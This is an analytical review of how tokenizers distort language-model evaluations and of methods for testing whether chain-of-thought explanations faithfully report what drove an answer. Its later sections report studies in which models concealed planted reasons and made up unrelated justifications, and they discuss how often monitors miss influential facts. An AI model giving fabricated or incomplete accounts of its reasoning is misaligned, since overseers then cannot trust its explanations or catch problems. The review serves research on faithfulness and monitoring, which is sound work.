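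All seven models read tokens, so these weak correlations don't show that tokens are harmless. Wang and colleagues trained pairs of models from scratch, one on ordinary tokens and the other on single bytes. On CUTE, a test of spelling and editing words, the byte models scored 99.2% with 200 million parameters and 99.9% with 3 billion, while the token models scored 69.9% and 80.8%. Byte models do more computation for the same text because a typical token covers about four bytes. But extra computation is unlikely to explain the gap, because the smallest byte model outscored the largest token model with less computation.

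With a vision encoder attached, the 3-billion-parameter byte model from the same pairs scored 42.4% on OCRBench, which tests reading text in images, compared with 34.7% for the token model. An evaluator could easily blame the encoder for mistakes that come partly from the language model's tokenizer.

### Models learn to spell their tokens

Models trained on tokens learn a good deal about spelling. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models sentences that mentioned a word without asking about it. Linear probes on the word's own tokens could identify its first, last and most frequent letter in every model. The probes did better than a baseline based on simple facts about the word, such as its length. About 70% of this advantage was present in the embedding, the vector that a model looks up for each token before its first layer.

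By contrast, the probes could not recover word length from the word's tokens any better than the floor, but they could recover it at the end of a prompt that asked for it. The model seems to compute the length only when a prompt requires it.

Probe results for the last letter also differed between small and large models. In Qwen3-0.6B, the probe on the word's tokens beat the floor by 30.7 points, but the probe at the answer position beat it by only 25.7. In the much larger Phi-4, the margins were 34.4 and 43.4 points. A small model may therefore fail to carry the spelling it has learned to the answer position, although probes alone cannot show which information the answer uses.

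Giving a model the letters is also not enough for every task. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) added each token's letters to its embedding, which raised accuracy on a letter-position task by 5.9%. Accuracy at writing words backwards stayed at 0%, because the models with and without the added letters both wrote the words forwards.

### Digits in groups of three

Llama 3.1's tokenizer splits long numbers into groups of three from the left, so 8492079913 becomes 849|207|991|3. A group's value then depends on how many digits follow it. Here "849" stands for 8,490 million, but in a nine-digit number it would stand for 849 million. Grouping from the right gives 8|492|079|913, with breaks where people place commas, and the last group always counts units.

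*Broken Tokens?* regrouped the digits in 1,000 addition and subtraction problems with ten-digit numbers, and the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 36.5% to 70.2% without further training. An evaluator who saw only the first score would have underestimated the model's arithmetic ability. Meister cites earlier work in which splitting digits differently changed accuracy in mathematics by about 20%.

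### Familiar text in unfamiliar pieces

The vocabulary usually contains single characters as well as longer tokens, so an evaluator can feed a model the same text one character at a time. *Broken Tokens?* did this with three models that had never trained on such splits. The table shows the results on MMLU, where guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy.

| Model | Usual tokens (%) | Single characters (%) | Drop (points) | Share of the score above guessing that remains (%) |
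|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 71.7 | 64.4 | 7.3 | 84 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.2 | 44.2 | 24.0 | 44 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 59.5 | 30.4 | 29.1 | 16 |

The questions contained the same information in both versions, so the drops in score measure only how well each model could access it, which differed between models. Qwen did almost as well with the unfamiliar pieces as with the usual ones, while OLMo did little better than guessing. The paper reports the share of its raw score that each model kept, which makes OLMo look better (51% on MMLU) because it includes correct guesses.

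Models became robust to character-split prompts when developers trained them to follow instructions. Before that stage, they answered such prompts with garbled text, though some of the garbled answers still fitted the question. *Broken Tokens?* suggests that these earlier models treat the split text as misspelled and imitate it. If so, an evaluator who scored only the answers would wrongly conclude that the models had not understood the prompt.

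The finer split raised Llama's accuracy at counting letters from 66.5% to 73.5%, and at describing what a piece of code does from 68.6% to 82.9%. But it lowered accuracy on CUTE, which also tests spelling, from 68.0% to 52.7%. Splitting text into characters makes letters easier to see but words harder to recognize, and the score reflects only the net effect.

### How current models do

In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Given four worked examples, GPT-OSS-20B and the models with at least 27 billion parameters mostly scored 90% or more on tasks involving short words: measuring a word's length, checking whether it contains a letter, recognizing palindromes and picking the longest of several strings. None of the eight could reliably copy out the text between two character positions in a document of 200 to 500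 words, and the best scored 6.75%.

Without written reasoning or examples, accuracy at stating a word's length fell from 97.7% for one-token words to 46.2% for words of six or more tokens. Larni and colleagues attribute this drop to tokenization. They also report that accuracy was higher for random strings than for English words with the same number of tokens. But length alone could explain both patterns, because words with more tokens are also longer and, by the study's averages, six tokens cover about 19 letters of English but only 11 of a random string.

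A better test in the same study matched random strings to English words of equal length. The random strings, which have more and shorter tokens, were easier in 23 of the 25 comparisons with a significant difference. Another 172 comparisons showed no significant difference.

Chatbots were still miscounting letters in 2026. On April 28, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could now count the r's in "strawberry", but users soon found that it failed on "cranberry" (TechRadar, 2026). *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) reported that in June, Google's AI Overview still said "Google" contained the letter p. These are single examples, so they don't give an error rate.

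Yank-Jacobs doubts that tokenization is the cause, since "strawberry" is a common word and its tokens must be familiar. However, even a familiar token doesn't show the model its letters. The objection is stronger if it means that a model can know the letters and still miscount them.

*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) reports such a limit in a task that involves no spelling. Dai and Fan asked 205 models how many identical items a list contained. Every model whose limit they could measure began to miscount at some list length, and the median was 50 items. Claude Fable 5 was nearly always exact up to 317 items.

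Changing the symbols made a large difference to how far individual models could count. One counted 89 copies of the letter "a" separated by commas, but only 19 when section signs separated them. Across 16 models and 11 sets of symbols, however, differences between models explained 77% of the variance in log counting limits, and the symbols explained only 6%. Changing the symbols also changes the tokenization, so tokenization is unlikely to be the main reason some models count further than others.

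### Splitting again and spelling out

An evaluator can test whether tokenization caused a wrong answer by splitting the same text into different tokens. Unfamiliar splits can also lower accuracy, so the test needs control questions that don't depend on letters. Suppose splitting the text into characters raises accuracy on letter questions from 60% to 66% and lowers it on the controls from 80% to 72%. If the unfamiliar split also lowered accuracy on the letter questions by 8 points, easier access to the letters raised it by 14 points, which leaves the observed gain of 6.

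This requires control over the tokens the model receives. Without that control, an evaluator can put spaces or hyphens between the letters, but Uzan and Pinter warn that the extra characters lengthen the input and make it unlike the model's training data.

Typing errors are a poor way to isolate the tokenizer's effect because they change the text as well as the tokens. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.4 without written reasoning averaged 90.8% on clean text and 9.3 points less on text with keyboard errors. The drop was larger with reasoning switched on. The paper attributes the drop to disrupted tokens, but some of it may come from the wrong letters.

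Another test is to ask the model to spell the word before it answers, which gives each letter its own token. If the model writes "s, t, r, a, w, b, e, r, r, y" and then counts three r's, it had access to the letters all along, and its earlier answer of two did not conceal anything. If it misspells the word, the problem is access to the letters. If it spells the word correctly but still counts two, the problem is counting.

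Reasoning improves accuracy on some tasks but not others. In *SyntaxBench*, it raised accuracy at finding the length of words with six or more tokens from 46.2% to 75%. But on palindromes, with four worked examples, Qwen3.6-27B scored 95.2% without reasoning and 88.6% with it. When models counted Dai and Fan's identical items, reasoning brought no median gain across 77 pairs of models that differed only in reasoning. Dai and Fan explain that a running count is of little use if nothing in the list shows how far the model has got.

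### Fourteen tokenizers, one training recipe

It is hard to isolate a tokenizer's effect by comparing existing models, because they also differ in data, size and training. Altıntaş and colleagues therefore trained 14 models with different tokenizers but the same architecture, training data mix and number of training steps. When a token appeared in several vocabularies, they gave it the same starting vector in each of those models.

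The models still differ in how much text they were trained on and in size. Each trained on about 100 billion tokens, which is roughly 100 gigabytes of text with the byte-level tokenizer and 471 gigabytes with Gemma 2's. Larger vocabularies also need more parameters, so the models' total parameter counts range from 1.3 to 2.3 billion.

The researchers chose simple questions that most of the models could answer, and native speakers of five languages then altered them in realistic ways, such as leaving out accents or adding typing errors. The score is

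relative drop = (accuracy on originals − accuracy on altered versions) / accuracy on originals.

| Tokenizer | English spelling and grammar errors | Noise in other languages | Decorative Unicode | Average over all alterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| ByT5 (bytes) | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| XGLM | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
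| Llama 3.2 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Tekken | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.27 |

TokenMonster has only 32,000 tokens, all learned from English text, yet the model that used it was the most robust. Altıntaş and colleagues suggest that TokenMonster splits words more consistently than other tokenizers do. Its model was also less accurate on the original questions, and measuring robustness by the relative drop in accuracy can favor weaker models. If one model falls from 90% to 72% on four-option questions and another falls from 72% to 58%, their relative drops are 0.20 and 0.19. But the second model lost a larger share of its accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing (30% against 28%).

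The evidence is thin for the paper's conclusion that tokenizer design matters more for robustness than model size. Apart from TokenMonster, the tokenizers' average drops all lie between 0.22 and 0.27. Enlarging a Llama-style model from 300 million to 7 billion parameters made almost as large a difference, reducing its average drop from 0.26 to 0.22.

### Can a tokenizer's features predict the results?

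*No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (Lopardo, Salim and colleagues, 2026) compares 29 measures of tokenizers, such as how well they compress text, with the results of 159 models on 48 benchmarks in nine languages.

The choice of tokenizer affected performance. Among the 14 models of *TokSuite*, the best and worst average scores within a language differed by 4.5 points, and scores on one analogy benchmark ranged from 36% to 82%. But no measure predicted the differences reliably. The strongest overall correlation was 0.27, which accounts for about 7% of the variance, and most measures correlated positively with scores on some tasks and negatively with scores on others.

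Results from a single set of models can be misleading. One of the paper's own measures, which rates how well tokens match natural units of language, had a correlation of −0.85 with English performance among the *TokSuite* models. That correlation is very strong but in the opposite direction from the one expected, and it did not hold in the paper's other sets of models.

Meister is more optimistic after training models with custom tokenizers and matching measures to particular abilities. Measures of how a tokenizer handles digits and line breaks correlated with task accuracy. The arithmetic result above makes this plausible, but the evidence comes from one family of models, and Lopardo and colleagues found that such correlations often fail to generalize.

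A gap of a few points between models with different tokenizers may therefore come from the tokenizers, and no formula can correct for it. A model's poor spelling is also weak evidence of poor ability elsewhere. Lopardo and colleagues grouped the *TokSuite* models' spelling tasks into seven sets, and scores on only one, with 40 questions in Farsi, correlated significantly with general performance.

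Evidence about individual words is weak as well. In *Broken Words, Broken Performance*, Pawar, Apte and colleagues (2025) scored texts by how badly a model's tokenizer splits their words. Texts that the model answered incorrectly had significantly worse splits in 17 of 28 combinations of model and dataset. They call bad splitting a weak cause of errors but claim only a correlation, since rare words are both harder to understand and more likely to be split.

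### The space before the answer

Tokenizers also affect scores through the evaluator's tool. In many multiple-choice tests, the prompt ends with "Answer:" and the evaluator compares the probabilities that the next token is A, B, C or D. The space after the colon can go at the end of the prompt, so that the evaluator looks up "D", or at the start of the answer, so that it looks up " D". These are different tokens, numbers 35 and 423 in Llama 3.1's vocabulary.

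*Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the two conventions on 15 models. On MMLU, the choice was enough to change which model came first.

| Accuracy on MMLU (%) | Space in the prompt | Space with the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.31 | 82.60 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.93 | 83.24 |

On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, Qwen's accuracy shifted by more than 11 points depending on whether the space before the answer letter was joined to the letter or made a separate token. On MMLU, joining them gave higher accuracy for all 15 models, and most models' probabilities also matched their actual accuracy better. Tokenizers normally join the space and the letter in "Answer: D", so a separate space probably gives the model an input that was rare in training.

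When Llama 3.1 8B reasoned in writing before it answered, the difference in accuracy shrank to half a point and was no longer significant. The difference disappeared when the labels were the numbers 1 to 4, because the tokenizer always separates a space from a digit.

Evaluators can detect this problem by scoring the same questions under both conventions. They can also score the full text of each option instead of its letter, but the options then differ in their number of tokens, which can affect their scores. A study that Meister cites found that making a string one token instead of two can raise its probability up to 17-fold. *TokSuite* adds up the log probabilities of all the tokens in an option and divides the sum by the option's length in bytes. This removes the dependence on the number of tokens, but it doesn't correct for any extra probability the model has learned to assign to strings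 that have their own token. In a hint test, the spacing must be the same with and without the hint, because a difference in spacing could change the answer by itself.

### Loss per token and loss per byte

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better. It is usually e raised to the average loss per token, so comparing two models' perplexities is misleading when they split the same text into different tokens.

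| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 20 | 25 |
| Loss per token (nats) | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Perplexity per token | 7.4 | 5.5 |
| Total loss (nats) | 40.0 | 42.5 |
| Bits per byte | 0.58 | 0.61 |

Model B looks better per token, but it needs more tokens and its total loss on the text is higher. The last row uses

bits per byte = total loss in nats / (number of bytes × ln 2),

which doesn't depend on how many tokens each model used. Wang and colleagues and Meister both compare their models this way.

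The correction is not perfect. The usual calculation counts only the standard way of splitting the text, but a model also gives some probability to other splits of the same string, so the result is slightly too high. The size of this error may differ between models. A tokenizer that discards information can also give its model an unfair advantage, because the model has less to predict.

The same problem affects oversight metrics that use token probabilities, such as the sufficiency measure described earlier, in which a separate model reads a chain of thought and predicts the answer. If one model reads every chain, they all go through the same tokenizer. For comparing results from different reading models, the total loss on the whole answer is safer than the average loss per token.

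### Concepts that take several tokens

Some tools for reading a model's internal state can name only single tokens. The best known is the logit lens, which treats a middle layer as if it were the last. Ignoring a normalization step, it gives each token t in the vocabulary the score

score(t) = uₜ · h,

where h is the activation and uₜ is the vector that the model uses to score t in its output. The evaluator then reads the highest-scoring tokens as a sign of what the model is processing.

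Phi-3.5-mini has no token for "antibiotics". Pawar and colleagues show that its tokenizer splits the word into "ant", "ib", "iot" and "ics". Suppose this model advises against a drug and explains that the patient takes antibiotics. An evaluator who searches the lens's output for "antibiotics" will never find it, even if that was the model's reason, and may conclude that the model made up its explanation and concealed its real reason. If "ant" scores highly, the evaluator may also suspect a hidden factor related to insects. An evaluator who uses the lens in a hint test can make the opposite mistake and conclude that a hint had no influence because its name has no token.

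The lens can miss a concept even when the concept's name is a single token. Acharya and colleagues cite a study of counting in which the direction representing the count was nearly perpendicular to the digits' output vectors. If d is that direction and uₜ · d = 0 for every digit t, adding any amount of d to the activation leaves every digit's score unchanged. A probe could read the count from such an activation even though the lens would not show it.

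The lens's failure to detect a count may still be informative. In six open models, Dai and Fan shifted the activation at the final position along the direction from which they could read the count, and the answer almost never changed. In three of the models, shifting activations along the same direction at the positions of the counted items did change the answer. So a count that the lens misses may have no direct effect at the final position but still influence the answer from other positions.

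To check whether the vocabulary caused the lens to miss a concept, evaluators can replace the word with a single-token synonym. For Mistral-7B, Pawar and colleagues give the example of "unexceptional", which takes four tokens, and "ordinary", which takes one. If the lens detects the concept only under the shorter name, its earlier absence is not evidence for or against concealment.

When no synonym exists, the evaluator can calculate the probability of the whole string at the point where the model is about to name its reason. If the model gives "ant" a probability of 0.5 and the next three pieces 0.8, 0.99 and 0.99, then "antibiotics" has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.39. The evaluator can compare that with the probabilities of other possible reasons. This shows how likely the model is to write each word, but not whether the concept influenced its decision. To test that, the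 evaluator still has to change the patient's medication in the prompt and see whether the advice changes.

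## How can an evaluator tell the causes apart in one test?

An evaluator can follow a single fact from the input to the score and check whether it gets through each stage.

| Check | If no | If yes |
|---|---|---|
| Is the fact in the input? | The model could only have guessed it, so the case says nothing about omissions | Continue |
| Can a probe recover it after the frozen component? | The component lost it, or the probe was too weak | The component kept it |
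| Does changing the fact change the answer? | The test found no influence for the explanation to hide | The fact influenced the answer |
| Does the model state the fact when asked directly? | Undecided | The model could have stated it |
| Does the scoring tool register such a statement? | The tool may have caused the apparent omission | The explanation really omits the fact |

The checks follow the fact's path, but testing the scoring tool first saves work because its output determines which cases count as omissions.

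The third check can correct a negative result from the second. If changing a number in an image, and nothing else, changes the answer, the encoder passed on information about the number even if the probe didn't find it.

Changing an input only once can miss its influence on the output. If a model rejects loans when debts exceed 40% of income, raising an applicant's debts from 25% to 30% of income has no effect, so the evaluator should try several values. Some models also give different answers to the same input, so the evaluator needs to rerun unchanged inputs to see how often that happens.

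For the fourth check, asking neutrally for the fact, such as "What number is printed beside the third bar?", works better than asking about the model's reasons. The fact should have many possible values, because a model can often guess a yes-or-no answer.

### An invented example

Suppose a vision-language model answers questions about 200 charts and explains its answers. Each chart has one key number that the question and caption don't reveal. People read the explanations, so automatic scoring errors can't affect the results. The model states the key number in 90 explanations and omits it in 110. The evaluator runs the second and third checks on the 110 omissions.

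| Omissions | Answer changes | Answer stays the same | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe recovers the number | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Probe fails | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Total | 44 | 66 | 110 |

In the 4 cases where the probe fails but the answer changes, the probe missed information that the encoder had kept, so the estimated ceiling has to rise. In the 36 cases where the probe fails and the answer doesn't change, the encoder probably lost the number, though a stronger probe might recover it. In another 30 cases, the number was available, but the test showed no sign that the model used it.

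That leaves 44 influential omissions. When the evaluator asks for those numbers directly, the model states 15 correctly. It could have included these 15 in its explanations, but the cause of the other 29 omissions is still undecided.

A rate also needs a denominator, so the evaluator changes the number in the 90 charts where the model did state it. The answer changes in 80 of them, which brings the influential facts to 80 + 44 = 124. Then

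lowest rate of expressible omissions = 15/124 = 12%

highest rate of expressible omissions = 44/124 = 35%

raw omission rate = 110/200 = 55%.

Sampling error widens the range to roughly 7% to 44%. The evaluator can narrow it by sampling several explanations per chart, as Zaman and Srivastava did in their hint test. If any explanation includes the number, the model could have stated it.

The range also depends on how well the third check worked. If the answer changes in 10% of reruns with an unchanged chart, it would change by chance on about 4 of the 40 charts where the probe failed, and the probe may have missed nothing. If the edits failed to reveal an influence in 10 of the other 66 omissions, the upper figure would be 54/134, or 40%.

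### Why a failed question settles nothing

In each of the 29 undecided cases, the model may have been able to state the number but didn't, or it may have been unable to. Experiments have produced both kinds of failure.

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, planted the cause of an answer themselves. They asked three models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and inserted into the model's reasoning a reason to leave out an expected item, such as Einstein. Some reasons were plausible (pseudoscientific groups had co-opted his name) and others were extreme (the model hates humans). The models included the expected item in more than 99% of responses without the insertion and in 7% to 44% with it.

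The researchers then asked the models why the item was missing. The models gave the inserted reason in 14.2% to 70.9% of cases when that reason was plausible and in 1.0% to 17.9% when it was extreme. Otherwise, they usually made up an unrelated explanation, such as wanting a range of scientific fields.

Qwen3-235B had the highest rate for both kinds of reason. Inability is unlikely to explain the drop from 70.9% to 17.9%, because the question and format were the same each time and the extreme reason is no harder to express.

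The rates are probably somewhat too low because Hao and colleagues report follow-up answers for all 30,000 responses with an inserted reason, including those that listed the item anyway. DeepSeek-R1 still listed the item in 43.6% of the responses with a plausible reason. If all its disclosures came from the other 56.4%, its disclosure rate for those responses would be 63% instead of 35.3%.

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) produced what looks like the other kind of failure. They used LoRA to train Qwen3-32B to choose between products on behalf of 100 fictional characters. Each character had five weights for product attributes, such as how much Gregor Samsa cares about a washing machine's noise or price. The training data included the right choices but not the weights. In a separate conversation, the model had to report how heavily it had weighed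 each attribute.

The researchers inferred the weights the model actually used from its choices and correlated them with its reports. After 1,000 training steps, its choices matched the intended preferences well (a correlation of 0.82), but its reports matched its choices poorly (0.25). After 3,000 steps, the correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although the model had never been trained to report.

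The report format was the same at both points, so it can't explain the poor early reports. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a model can report a preference only if it stores the preference in a layer early enough that its existing machinery for verbalizing can use it.

To test this, they trained only some layers of the 40-layer Qwen3-14B and froze the rest. The model reported its preferences poorly when they trained every layer, and much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. When they trained only later layers, the correlation between reports and choices was around zero or negative. Freezing part of a network can therefore improve its reports if doing so forces new information into a place from which the model can report it.

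The model at step 1,000 and the models that hid the reason for omitting Einstein would all pass the third check and fail the fourth. An evaluator who saw only that pattern couldn't tell which kind of failure it was.

### Looking inside for the difference

Atkinson and colleagues also looked for a sign of accurate reporting inside the model. They estimated how much each part of a small added network contributed to choices and to reports, then computed the cosine similarity between the two sets of contributions. A high value means the same parts drive both.

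Each of the 32 pairs had one model built on the step-3,000 model and one built on the step-1,000 model. Average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. Contributions to reports peaked at layer 38 in both groups. Contributions to choices peaked at layer 38 in the accurate models and at layer 49 in the inaccurate ones.

The measure separates the groups better than it classifies individual models. The standard deviations were 0.26 and 0.10, so if both groups were normally distributed, a cutoff of 0.2 would misclassify about 29% of the accurate reporters and 12% of the inaccurate ones. Atkinson and colleagues treat high similarity as good evidence of accurate reporting, but low similarity as only weak evidence against it.

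Every accurate model was also built on the later checkpoint and every inaccurate one on the earlier checkpoint, so the similarity may partly reflect other differences between the checkpoints. Within the earlier checkpoint, the correlation between similarity and accuracy across 100 characters was only 0.197, so similarity explained about 4% of the variation in accuracy.

### The scoring tool changes the result

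*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) shows how much the last check can matter. Young applied three scoring tools to the same 10,276 responses, all from hint tests in which a model had switched to the hinted answer. A search for set phrases counted 74.4% of the responses as acknowledging the hint. Adding a panel of three language models to review the rest raised the figure to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether each response treated the hint as a reason for its answer, counted 69.7%.

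The tools' results differed most for hints that appeal to a model's tendency to agree with people. The panel pipeline counted 97.3% of the 2,034 responses to these hints as faithful, while Claude counted 53.9%. Only the pipeline found an acknowledgment in 883 responses, and only Claude found one in 2. Most of the 883 apparently mentioned the hint but, in Claude's judgment, did not rely on it.

In the procedure above, a mention shows that the model can state the fact and that an overseer can see it, but not that the explanation gives the fact its true role. Mixing these two standards can reverse a ranking. Qwen3.5-27B, for example, ranked first of 12 models under the pipeline and seventh under Claude. Young recommends reporting the range across several tools.

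### Metrics tested against known answers

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) points out that researchers who don't know a model's underlying reasoning have no definitive measure of faithfulness and must rely on proxies. Zaman and Srivastava avoided this problem by using the pairs of edited models described in the opening section, for which the right verdict is known. A metric's score is the share of pairs in which it rates the model's own explanation above the other model's, with ties counting as half, so random ratings would score 0.5.

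The table gives the scores for metrics that apply to chains of thought, with Qwen2.5-7B first and Gemma-2-9B second.

| Metric | Simple facts | Analogies | Counting objects | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | 0.83 / 0.89 | 0.56 / 0.81 | 0.63 / 0.84 | 0.68 / 0.59 |
| Cutting the explanation short | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.53 / 0.86 | 0.57 / 0.72 | 0.47 / 0.44 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.53 / 0.43 | 0.59 / 0.64 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.54 / 0.40 |
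| Paraphrasing | 0.56 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 0.43 | 0.43 / 0.39 | 0.45 / 0.53 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.44 / 0.49 |

CC-SHAP compares how much each input word contributes to the answer with how much it contributes to the explanation. On analogies, it identified the right explanation 94% of the time for one model and 32% for the other. But the answer key for analogies is doubtful, because the supposedly faithful explanation was the more predictable one for the edited models in fewer than half of the pairs.

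The filler-token metric did best overall and was the only one to beat chance on every task with both models. These scores come from a version that measures how much the model's confidence in its answer falls when dots replace the explanation. A version that records only whether the answer changes scored between 0.44 and 0.50 on all four tasks with Qwen. The filler-token results for the hint tests described earlier come from that yes-or-no version, so they are weak evidence about individual chains.

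Filler tokens may also succeed for a simpler reason. If the same three dots replace both explanations, the two altered inputs are identical, so the metric only selects the explanation that made the model more confident. In the main experiments, the edited facts were in the prompt, so a model could become more confident because an explanation agreed with the prompt.

Each unfaithful explanation in the benchmark gives a wrong reason rather than leaving out the right one, so the benchmark doesn't directly test omissions. A metric that does well on it may not detect them.

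Human labels provide another kind of answer key. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) compared eleven detection methods with people's judgments of individual chains. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay and Aryal, 2026) used those judgments to analyze correct and incorrect answers separately. Metrics based on model behavior could partly distinguish faithful chains from justifications produced after the fact when the answer was correct. Most of the unfaithful chains had wrong answers, though, and on those no such metric did detectably better than chance. A language model judge did better in both cases, but its score also fell, from 0.83 on correct answers to 0.68 on wrong ones.

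A standard metric that removes reasoning steps tended to rank chains in the opposite order from the human labels. Angdembay and Aryal also found that the benchmark's documentation did not match the meaning of its labels, a mismatch its maintainers have since corrected. Even correct labels record what people inferred from the text, whereas editing a model or planting a reason gives the evaluator some control over the cause.

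### When no available test separates two models

Suppose two loan models reject an applicant and both give low income as the reason. The first model's decision depends on income, but the second's depends on postcode, and it adds the income explanation afterwards. If the evaluator always changes income and postcode together, both models respond identically, and no analysis of those responses can reveal which explanation is false.

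Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026), in *SIFT*, state this as a theorem. Let R(M) be the full record of how model M responds to every intervention the evaluator can make, and let g be any rule that turns the record into a verdict. Then

if R(M₁) = R(M₂), then g(R(M₁)) = g(R(M₂)).

The proof takes one step, because a function gives the same output for the same input. The result holds even if one model's explanation describes how it reached its answer and the other model's explanation played no part in its answer. Collecting more responses of the same kind or using a more powerful classifier cannot help.

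An evaluator can tell the causes apart by using a new kind of intervention. In the loan example, this only requires changing the postcode while leaving the income alone. The theorem also shows that "no influence" in the third check means no influence that the changes tried so far could reveal.

Mohammad and colleagues suggest using the model's internal states as further evidence, but these don't guarantee a unique explanation either. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined small networks trained on simple logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. It found many parts of a network that each reproduced the network's behavior perfectly, and several valid interpretations of the same part, even under strict causal tests.

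Internal evidence also brought only a small practical gain in *SIFT*. The paper's own detector, which tracks a model's internal states as it writes, scored 0.72 on a combined measure of stability and sensitivity, against 0.67 for the best existing detector, but it gave no verdict on 51% of the chains. Averaging an existing detector over four random seeds raised its score to 0.71. More than 80% of the instability in the detectors' verdicts came from random seeds, so an evaluator should repeat the scoring before attributing a changed verdict to the model.

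### Do ceilings excuse poor models?

A developer could use the argument about frozen components to make a bad system look good. In the worked example at the start, the system with the worse encoder had the lower raw score (50% against 60%) but the higher score relative to its ceiling (71% against 60%). A developer who reported only scores relative to the ceiling would benefit from choosing a worse encoder.

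Psychologists face a similar problem when unreliable measurements weaken a correlation. They correct for this by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. The correction is larger when the measures are less reliable. For example, an observed correlation of 0.30 becomes 0.43 if both reliabilities are 0.7, but only 0.33 if both are 0.9.

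The objection is strongest when the developer estimates the ceiling after seeing the score, because the developer can then pick the weakest of several probes, which gives the lowest ceiling and the most flattering result. The evaluator should therefore choose the probes, the test cases and the floor before scoring the model. The only later change should be to raise the ceiling if new evidence requires it, as the 4 charts did in the example.

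Fixing the ceiling in advance doesn't remove the incentive to choose a poor component, so evaluators have to report the raw score beside the normalized one. The raw scores show that the 60% system gives its users more than the 50% system. Someone also chose the frozen component, so its losses count against the system even when they don't make its explanations less honest.

Overseers also need to know how often they miss something that affected the answer, whatever the cause. Li and colleagues argue that evidence of faithfulness doesn't establish that a monitor can catch problems, or vice versa. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) measures the two separately. It tests faithfulness by checking whether a chain of thought helps an observer predict the model's answer to a related question. It tests monitorability by intervening to change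 the model's answer and checking whether a monitor that reads only the chain can detect the influence.

In the chart example, the key number affected the answer in 124 cases, and the overseer couldn't see it in 44 of them, or 35%. That figure doesn't depend on how many of the 44 numbers the model could have stated. If an automatic monitor replaced the human readers and missed 10 of the 80 influential numbers that the model did state, the total missed would rise to 54 of 124, or 44%. A better encoder alone would fix none of these cases, because the number had already affected the answer in all of them.
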